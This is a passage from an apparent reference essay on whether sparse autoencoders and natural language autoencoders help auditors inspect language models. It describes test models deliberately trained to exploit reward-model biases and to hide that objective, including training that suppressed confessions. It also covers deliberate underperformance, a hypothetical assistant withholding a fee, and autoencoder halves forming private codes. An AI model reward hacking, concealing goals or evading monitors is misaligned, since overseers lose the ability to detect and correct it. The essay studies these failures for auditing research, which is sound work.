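Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with feature probes that came close to the linear probe. He thought a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because it was a bad SAE or because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model. Marks seems right that sparse probes can't distinguish these possibilities. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor looking for harmful requests, though, because she needs another tool in either case if no feature reliably picks them out.

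Marks proposed a test he considers fairer, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something similar without an SAE. They took the 100 directions along which the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied most on a set of role-played deceptions. A language model described how the examples at the two ends of each direction differed and rated how well that difference would generalize to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 highest-rated directions and trained a probe on only those.

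On a test about hiding insider trading in a report, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. Yoo and Skapars also let a search procedure choose directions by checking them against labelled test data, which gave 0.929, so the descriptions had closed 78% of the gap without any such data. On deliberate underperformance, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training set, but they favour Marks's view that understanding can help a detector generalise if someone uses that understanding. In its comparison, DeepMind selected the features for its feature probes by statistics alone.

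### What this means for an audit

The harmful-intent study bears most directly on "this feature detects X", one of the four kinds of finding that an auditor can draw from features. It shows that a feature can look like a good detector on familiar text and do noticeably worse on new text, where a linear probe still works. The study also weakens "the model has no X", since a feature may fail to activate on requests that can be clearly identified as harmful from the raw activations. The linear probe's success supports "the model represents X", at least in the weak sense that the information is there, and the SAE isn't needed to show it. The study didn't alter any activations, so it can't show whether a feature causes a behaviour.

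The bank auditor could test her "withholding information from someone" feature against a linear probe, but only 3 of her 40 answers about early repayment mention the fee, which is far too few to train a probe. If she got more by telling the assistant to mention fees, the probe might learn to detect her instruction rather than the withholding. Features have an advantage at this stage because they exist before anyone has collected examples. Once she has enough uninstructed answers that mention the fee and enough that omit it, she should train the probe and compare it with the feature on questions about another topic, such as mortgages.

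DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority, partly because of its harmful-intent study. Nanda says that team members disagreed about how much weight the study deserved. The team also cited known defects in SAEs, the shortage of convincing successes, and poor results elsewhere, including AxBench's on steering and those of a parallel comparison of probes on many data sets. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, test models built to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer.

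Marks thought some of these results should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general. He doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it has found, so a task that such a probe can do doesn't require understanding the model.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain helpful for exploring behaviour that nobody can yet explain. Later in 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for its newer Gemma 3 models. Fomin's best result for features, on Gemma-3-27B, used an SAE from that collection.

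## Does the gap persist on other tasks, and are features better at exposing flawed data?

The harmful-intent study covered only one concept, so its result could be specific to that concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on 113 data sets. The two studies share two authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

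### 113 data sets and four hard conditions

Each data set asks a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from fairly easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at layer 20 for the last token. Their feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on raw activations, including a linear probe, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

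With so many SAEs and data sets, some feature probes will beat the ordinary classifiers by luck. To guard against this, the team trained all five ordinary classifiers, chose the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measured its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the process with feature probes among the candidates and checked whether the test score rose. Adding the probes can also lower the score. For example, if the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and a feature probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the probe is chosen and the test score falls by 0.02.

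With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a feature probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no surprise, since an SAE loses some information. The team expected features to help when the data were poor, for much the same reasons as DeepMind's team had. They tried four such conditions:

- little data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024
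- unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% of the examples positive
- wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- shifted data, with test texts of a different kind from the training texts (eight data sets only)

Adding feature probes gave no meaningful improvement at any amount of data or class balance. The practitioner picked them on up to 40 data sets, but with only a handful of examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the team broke those ties in favour of features.

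Validation scores are a poor guide when the labels are wrong or the test data differ in kind from the training data, so in those cases the team compared a linear probe directly with one feature probe. The feature probe had no overall advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted data. The results for plentiful data, little data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels also held on Llama-3.1-8B, but the team did not repeat the shifted-data test on that model.

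One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training texts and French test texts. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it never fires on the French phrase. Anyone checking the label would have used English text, where it was accurate.

The team also ran a test close to the one Marks considers fairer, which uses an understanding of the features to choose among them. For three of the shifted tasks, the team had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight features by relevance, based on their labels. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and lowered it on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from shifting the data. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, yet that feature had the best score of the eight on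 the French texts (0.65), and nobody has explained why.

### How early gains disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels were more hopeful in a first post a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that features repeatedly looked promising until they compared them with a stronger method. For example, features seemed to do better on some very noisy data sets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. When they picked by validation score, as a practitioner must, they couldn't reliably tell when a feature probe would do better.

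Something similar happened when they let probes read the whole text. Probes on the last token's features beat the ordinary classifiers on only 2.2% of data sets. With max-pooling, the feature probes won on 19.6%, but the ordinary classifiers were still reading only the last token. The team then added a linear probe that learns which tokens matter:

score = w₁(v · x₁) + w₂(v · x₂) + … + w_T(v · x_T)

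Here x₁ to x_T are the activations at the T tokens, and v acts as an ordinary linear probe. The weight wₜ is exp(q · xₜ) divided by the sum of exp(q · xₛ) over all tokens s, where q is a second learned vector. Tokens whose activations point along q therefore get more weight. With this probe among the alternatives, features performed best on 8.7% of data sets.

This also weakens the earlier result on biological weapons, in which Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both features and raw activations and found a slight advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that max-pooling is a poor way to use raw activations, because a single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own. They couldn't rerun the comparison because they had no access to the data.

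A reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that the study used one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept with a few features at some other layer, a sparse feature probe at layer 20 will fail, while a linear probe can still combine many weak signals. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted it would make a big difference. The objection seems right in principle, so the win rates may somewhat understate how well features perform. They are still a reasonable guide for an auditor who has an SAE for only one or two layers.

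### Better reconstructions without better probes

Newer SAE designs rebuild activations more accurately from the same number of active features. To test whether more accurate reconstruction also means more useful features, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from SAEs of eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probes from the newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

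Reconstruction still has some relevance, though. When the team compared SAEs of a single design, those with more active features per token gave better probes, and such SAEs generally reconstruct better too. But better reconstruction at a fixed number of active features, which designers have mostly aimed for, didn't clearly improve the probes.

A good reconstruction score is therefore not a sign that an auditor's findings are sound. The score is an average over everything in the activations, and the concept she cares about may be a tiny part of that. If withholding accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that loses it completely can still reconstruct the other 99.9%. A bad score is more informative because it shows that a lot is missing, which matters most if she wants to conclude that the model lacks a particular concept.

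### Can benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Researchers also compare SAEs using benchmarks meant to measure feature quality more directly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. One check ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs is noise. If s is the standard deviation across the five runs, the scores of two SAEs that are each tested once must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference can be distinguished from noise.

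| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes with 5 features on the 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (50 features) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last two tests measure whether zeroing a few features removes one concept without affecting others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as treating all doctors as men, and measures how much of that bias the zeroing removes. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether zeroing the features for one profession damages the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. An auditor might take a high score on either test as a sign that she can safely interpret the effect of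 zeroing a feature.

Both tests have worse problems than noise. With 500 features zeroed, scores on both fell as the SAEs received more training. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and added a perfect SAE made from the true features. On spurious correlation removal with 10 features zeroed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features zeroed, scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

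The probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' data sets was the most reliable, but it too did not reliably detect small differences. Chanin trained four slight variants of one SAE design from three random starting points each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. With 16 features, the probing test ranked a different variant first for each starting point.

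Kantamneni and colleagues also used 16 features for their main comparison of the eight designs. The test can distinguish very different SAEs, so they would probably have detected a large improvement, but they could have missed a modest one. Reconstruction error is easy to measure precisely, which may be partly why researchers rely on it, but it may not measure what an auditor needs.

### Cues and wrong labels in data

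Features have a better record at exposing flaws in data. One example is the question-mark cue in the harmful-intent study. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have found it with linear probes alone unless they had read the examples. Because the flaw was in the data, they could have used any model with good SAEs to find it, even if it wasn't the model they wanted to monitor.

Bricken and colleagues found a subtler cue in their synthetic prompts about biology. One feature that pushed the classifier strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. In three of their synthetic data sets, it was active in 10–15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. When they removed the feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets but no worse on the prompts written by people. The synthetic sets evidently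 shared the cue, so good scores on them would have hidden the classifier's reliance on it.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find two more flaws, then found both again without an SAE. The first was in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. To find this without features, the team ran their linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. The tokens it scored highest were mostly punctuation marks.

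The second flaw was in CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA marks as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." A linear probe trained on CoLA's labels also flagged that sentence. Three language models judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25%. In an earlier check with human judges, the disagreement rate was 13%.

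If we take the vote as the truth, the single feature was right far more often than the linear probe on the sentences where the vote disagreed with CoLA. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would get half of these sentences right, while a classifier that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would get them all wrong. On the whole test set, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate. The feature's real advantage is that it was never exposed to the wrong labels, so it couldn't learn them.

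The feature labels were sometimes misleading. The best feature for recognising places in Italy (0.989) was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". In four other data sets, the best feature was labelled as mathematical and programming notation, but it worked because the texts in the two classes differed in length. Someone who read only the label would have been puzzled and would have had to look at the texts to find the flaw.

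Simpler methods can therefore find at least some of the same flaws. The *Takeaways* post still calls this kind of work the best current case for SAEs, for two reasons. Finding the flaws was much easier with features, because public catalogues already have feature labels and example texts. And a linear probe gives only one direction, so examining it may reveal only the strongest cue. Nobody has yet tested either advantage properly, for example by giving two teams the same flawed data and a deadline.

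### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalize this pattern in *Position*. They point out that SAEs have mostly done worse than other methods on tasks where someone names a concept in advance and then detects it, steers with it or removes it from a model, all of which can be done in many other ways. They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, because an SAE provides a long list of candidates to search for those that meet some condition.

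Their first main example is a method Movva and others developed to find what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and turns those features' labels into hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. These hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from rival methods, including simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

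In the second example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, which the researchers then confirmed by altering the model's activity.

The strongest part of the argument is that when a feature suggests a concept matters, a researcher can look for the concept directly in the data and stop using the feature. A feature that misses half of the relevant cases is a poor detector, but it can still give someone the right idea. For example, the bank auditor's feature led her to read the 40 answers about early repayment. Only 3 of them mention the fee, and that count is correct whether or not the feature's label is.

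However, checking can only eliminate false leads. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, the researcher has no lead to check. There is also less evidence for audits than for data analysis. The headline study used the SAE only to read text, and its findings were about headlines and readers. The rhyming study did discover something about a model, but it is a case study and didn't measure whether other methods would have found the same thing. Kantamneni and colleagues' results show why that comparison matters.

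Peng and colleagues concede that their distinction isn't sharp, because SAEs have also had some success with known concepts, including in Arad and colleagues' steering experiments. They also accept that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts has little reason to change their mind. Auditors have both kinds of problem. An auditor checking whether a model helps with biological weapons can name the concept and should start with a linear probe, but one checking whether anything is wrong with a model has no specific concept to probe for.

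### An audit of GPT-2's mistakes

A small audit shows that a discovery can hold up even when the explanation offered with it fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, 300 sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". It got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. They then compared 24,576 features at layer 8 between the failures and the successes.

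The feature most strongly linked to failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Its average strength was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It was linked to failure because John gave "the keys" in 45 of the sentences, and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those (93.3%) but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The label suggests, perhaps wrongly, that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

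Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation in three ways:

- They set the feature to zero in the 45 sentences. If it caused the failures, accuracy should have gone up, but it went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- They predicted failures from raw activations, with an AUROC of 0.929. The top 100 features did no better, at 0.927, and the "keys" feature alone scored 0.839.
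- They repeated the audit with sentences from five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature came first in only one of the five.

Zeroing one feature at one layer rules out the simple explanation that the label suggested, but several features could still cause the failures together, or the damage could happen in an earlier layer. The finding that GPT-2 fails on "the keys" doesn't depend on any such explanation, because it comes from the unmodified model's answers.

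A table of failures by object would have revealed the same problem without an SAE, and would have been easy to make with only eight objects. Ordinary conversations have no short list of things to tabulate, so features might save an auditor more work there, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not test that. When they left out the sentences about keys, the number of features significantly linked to failure fell from 146 to 5, and they found no clear explanation for the remaining mistakes.

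## Did features reveal the planted objective, or the documents that planted it?

Researchers at Anthropic built a test model whose many odd habits have a single cause, an objective it was trained not to reveal. Such a model is more worrying than GPT-2, which was not trained to hide its trouble with keys. Since 2025, several groups have audited the test model or an open copy of it. SAE features helped in early audits, when the SAE's training text included the invented documents that had taught the model its objective, but they stopped helping when those documents were left out.

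### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The language model learns to write whatever scores highly. A reward model can systematically favour something the human raters don't want, and the language model may then learn to exploit this bias.

The test model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages in which Anthropic made it. The first stage used ordinary text mixed with invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that doesn't exist, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) The fictional paper lists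 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of answers that send the user to a doctor.

In the second stage, Anthropic trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The trained model puts chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong, and doesn't admit the reason when asked. To win the game, an auditor has to find that reason, not just list the model's odd habits.

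### The audits of 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and others, 2025) describes the first audit. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and others, success in the early audits depended crucially on access to the training data.

Marks later remarked that semantic search was competitive with the SAE. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning rather than their exact words, and it doesn't need access to a model's activations. He took this almost entirely as a sign that auditors need interpretability less often than he had thought, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand without it.

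People can play the game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Bricken and others at Anthropic in July 2025, therefore tested AI agents on it. The agents could chat with the test model, search its training data and look at SAE features. In one run, an agent guessed from features that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The agents had been developed on this game, so both rates might be lower on a model they had not been tuned on.

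Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning, but the SAE's contribution depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents.

The SAE that worked was trained on text that stated the planted objective, which is a serious problem for using the result as evidence about real audits.

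### The retest of May 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE trained only on generic text and compared that SAE with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The description replaces the list of features that an SAE would produce.

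The auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the test model. The researchers varied whether it also had the SAE, the NLA or a search tool for the training data, and how much of that data it could search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

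| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% |
| All stages of training | No reliable gain | Wins rise |
| First stage only, with the invented documents | No reliable gain | No gain, because search alone does well |

The SAE's features pointed to individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none represented the idea that reward models have biases and that the model was exploiting them. An agent with these features could list some of the model's habits without knowing what connected them.

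The NLA had almost the opposite strength, helping agents connect a habit to its cause without significantly increasing the number of habits they found. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions of this habit as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

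Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seem to have assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, so they mostly searched data from those stages when they had it. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. So even an excellent search tool can fail if the auditor searches the wrong data.

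A win rate of 12–15% is also low for practical use. At 13%, five independent runs would include at least one win about half the time, but in a real audit nobody could grade the reports, so the auditor would have to work out which one to believe.

The scoring also doesn't clearly separate finding the objective from finding the documents. A report won if it established that the model knew of its biases as a "known, documented phenomenon", for example by naming the Oxford study. An agent that correctly concluded "this model does whatever it expects its grader to like", without any sign that the model had read about such graders, might have lost. The researchers had also changed the 2025 grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's activations, which they thought the old rules undervalued. That change seems fair, and an SAE with the right feature would have benefited from it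 too.

### An index or a concept?

There are two possible explanations for why the SAE needed the documents. The first is that it worked as an index. In that case, a feature fires on the chocolate recipe, the agent looks up the passages where that feature fires most strongly, and it reads the answer in those about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this worry themselves, suggesting that SAEs may be a complicated form of semantic search for incriminating data.

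On the second reading, the test model really does represent what its habits have in common, but an SAE can learn a feature for this only if it comes up often enough in the SAE's training text. The loss from the first section of this reference shows why. Suppose a concept appears in a share p of all tokens, with strength a along its own direction. An SAE without a feature for it pays a² in reconstruction error each time. With a feature, the best strength is a − λ/2, and the loss falls to λa − λ²/4. The average benefit of having the feature is therefore

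p(a² − λa + λ²/4) = p(a − λ/2)²

Let λ be 0.4. Learning a concept of strength 1 that appears once in 10 million tokens reduces the SAE's average loss by 0.64 / 10,000,000, or 0.000000064. Learning a faint pattern of strength 0.3 that appears once in 10,000 tokens reduces it by 0.01 / 10,000, or 0.000001, which is about 16 times as much. An SAE with room for only one more feature will therefore learn the faint pattern. If we add enough documents to the SAE's training data that the concept appears once in 1,000 tokens, learning the concept reduces the loss by 0.00064, so the SAE will learn it instead, even though the audited model hasn't changed.

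The second reading has some direct support. Lindsey and colleagues found features related to reward-model bias in the test model, often active at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written any of its answer. A feature that responded only to the documents' wording should not fire there, so the activations at that token probably share something with the activations on the documents.

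The NLA gives similar evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on generic text, at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had found their feature. On nine test prompts, some as general as a question about hidden goals, its descriptions increasingly used terms related to reward-model bias as training went on, and sometimes named the Oxford study. However, the NLA started as a copy of the test model, which had been trained on the documents. It might have produced "reward-model bias" only because it had learned to associate the term with details such as an out-of-place chocolate bar.

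NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned single biases but not reward models, which counts against pure association. If the NLA were only associating chocolate with the study, it should have mentioned reward models at this later layer too. A more direct check would be to run the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it writes or reads the same recipe. If the NLA still mentioned reward-model bias, the words would be coming from the NLA and not from the activation.

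This layer-dependence is also a practical worry. The researchers knew from earlier work where to look, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't.

The two readings are compatible, and I think it is more useful to ask how much of the SAE's help came from its features' directions in activation space and how much from the example passages used to explain them. Adding the documents to the SAE's training text can improve the directions, and it can also put the Oxford study among the examples. To separate these effects, researchers could give one agent an SAE trained with the documents but show it only generic examples for each feature, and give another agent an SAE trained without the documents but show it passages from them. If only the second agent succeeded, the SAE would have helped mainly as an index to the documents.

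Other research on SAEs makes the second reading plausible in general. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data, across three language models and four SAE designs. The chance of finding the same features again kept improving substantially with more data, while measures of how well the SAE functions followed a different pattern. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained when more data would still change its features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the features of an optimal SAE must meet, such as that no feature fires only when another one does. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar. Neither study looked at hidden objectives, but both give an auditor reason to distrust a generic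 SAE on a model with unusual training.

### The open replication

The best evidence that a generic SAE might still help comes from a replication of the test model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 46 of the biases. The model also began to exploit the five held-out biases more, which it had only read about. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than 46 separate habits.

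At that stage the model still confessed easily. When asked about its odd way of writing probabilities, it attributed the habit to biased reward models and cited research from Oxford. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it not to confess, and its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

Next they looked for the objective with a public SAE from Goodfire that had never been trained on the documents. They ran the prompts from the model's bias training through it, summed each feature's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the top 20 features. One of them, feature 30277, fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also fired on the invented documents where they mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases.

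A feature from a generic SAE connected many of the habits to each other and to their source. This fits the idea that the model has a real concept of exploiting biases, and it counts against the view that an SAE must be trained on the documents to find such a concept.

But an auditor who came across feature 30277 might well have ignored it. In the original Llama model, it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and on text about machine learning. A label based on those passages wouldn't suggest a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had the documents to compare. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win one.

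The text itself might also explain some of the pattern. Population figures and decimals look technical, so a feature for technical text might fire on them in any model. Film recommendations and appeals to vote are harder to explain this way. Running the same answers through the original Llama would show how much of the firing comes from the text and how much from the training.

In a smaller study, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend looked for features linked to hiding the objective. The study used 3,573 pairs of answers, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. Hoffend had earlier found 43 features that were more active on the concealing answers, and in this study followed four of them through the model's training.

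Two of these features seemed to respond to polite deflection, one to praise for the question and the other to stock phrases about being an AI. Before the training against confessions, each feature's average strength differed by less than 0.005 between the two kinds of answer. Afterwards, the praise feature was 0.040 higher on the concealing answers and the stock-phrase feature was 0.012 higher. Hoffend concludes that this training taught the model to deflect questions.

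That may be right, but the pairs appear to come from the data that taught the model to conceal. The features could partly reflect a learned preference for these particular answers, which would again make the features a guide to the training data. A third feature was most strongly linked to answers that conceal after the model had read the documents and before any other training. It was probably responding to something in the wording of the answers. Hoffend suggests it might be a crude "hide this" signal, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model confessed readily at that stage.

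The method has other weaknesses, some of which Hoffend points out. It averages the activations over a whole answer before passing them to the SAE, although SAEs normally process one token at a time. It also doesn't alter any features, so it can't show that any of them causes the concealment. And an auditor of a real model wouldn't have thousands of confessions to compare with.

Hoffend also tested whether the model follows the preferences of reward models more than those of other readers. Prompts stated that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred something, such as bullet points or mentions of historical figures. The answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. At first sight, this suggests that the model has no special tendency to satisfy reward models.

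I would give this very little weight. There was no control condition without a stated preference, and the automatic checks were crude. For example, any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points. In two of the conditions, exactly 600 of 750 answers passed, which could happen if four of the five checks nearly always succeeded and the fifth nearly always failed. If so, the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

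Other researchers use the open copy to test methods that rely on what a model can report about itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which gives a model an honest second persona that auditors can switch on, says standard techniques have a 0% detection rate on this copy. That figure shouldn't count against SAEs, since the replication tried only a brief feature analysis and never scored an SAE audit. Experiments in *Did you lie?* (2026) suggest that Llama 3.3 70B is unreliable at describing itself, with or without the hidden objective, so a method based on self-reports could fail on this model and still work on a better one.

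### How far to trust a description in English

NLAs have their own version of the problem with labels, so an auditor can't avoid it by switching to them, even if they sometimes find an objective that generic SAEs miss. An SAE label can be wrong about a feature, but the feature's strength is still a fixed calculation on the activation. An NLA is a whole language model, so its output can include things that the activation doesn't contain.

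Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur over several tokens are also more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about the model, such as "The model regards this as a reward-model bias", can't be checked this way.

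Accurately reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that every claim in the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that first says an activation goes with words like "sorry" and then says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate. Similarly, "chocolate in a recipe, a known reward-model bias" could score well mostly because it mentions chocolate.

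Experiments suggest that the worry is real. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from plausible descriptions and another from implausible ones. After training, the two NLAs accounted for 70% and 68% of the variance in the activations, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, the two halves of an NLA consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

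Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. So hidden codes may not be a problem in the NLAs used in the auditing game, but the descriptions could still contain false claims in plain English.

Newer NLAs may be more reliable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims by letting NLAs use several layers and tokens at once. It also tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state, or detect when a hint had misled it or when it was making something up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. An auditor therefore can't assume that the NLA with the best reconstruction is the best one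 for auditing.

NLAs also need more compute than SAEs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, while it is practical to run an SAE on far more text. An audit could sensibly use features to choose the tokens, use an NLA to generate a hypothesis about what is going on there, and then test the hypothesis by some other means. The testing is hard because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the answer is known for a test model but not for a deployed model with a hidden objective.

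### An objective that nobody wrote down

Anthropic notes that in practice the data responsible for a hidden objective might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible. Suppose the bank trained its assistant on customer ratings, and customers who learned about the early-repayment fee gave lower ratings. The assistant could learn not to mention the fee even though no document describes such a policy.

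If an SAE is mainly an index, it offers the bank auditor little in this case. It might lead her back to the rated conversations, but she could find those by searching for loans, and she would learn more from a table of ratings with and without the fee.

She has a better chance if an SAE can find a real concept once it has enough examples. She could train one on the assistant's own conversations, where the reason for the omission, if the model represents one, should come up often. But she would still need to understand the feature. Its example passages would be about loans, cards and overdrafts, each with something missing, and whoever labelled it would have to notice the omission and guess the motive, which the documents had already spelled out in the test model's case.

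There might also be no shared concept to find, because a model that has learned 47 biases from rewards need not represent what they have in common. In that case, features for chocolate and bottled water would be a fairly complete account of the problem, and looking for a single objective behind them would be a waste of time. The Oxford documents made a shared concept much more likely, because they described the biases together and gave them a name.

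This makes the test model easier to audit than many real ones might be. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour. They also cite work in which simple interpretability methods recovered the training data of some document-trained models. The NLA's success deserves the same caution as the SAE's, since it also relied on a model trained on documents about the planted objective.

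Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability will come from cases where no available data isolate the part of a model's reasoning that worries us. His example is a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe. These answers can match on every question people know how to grade. He says he always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, loosely tied to the model's internal mechanisms. He also says that if any interpretability is useful, even vague interpretability should be.

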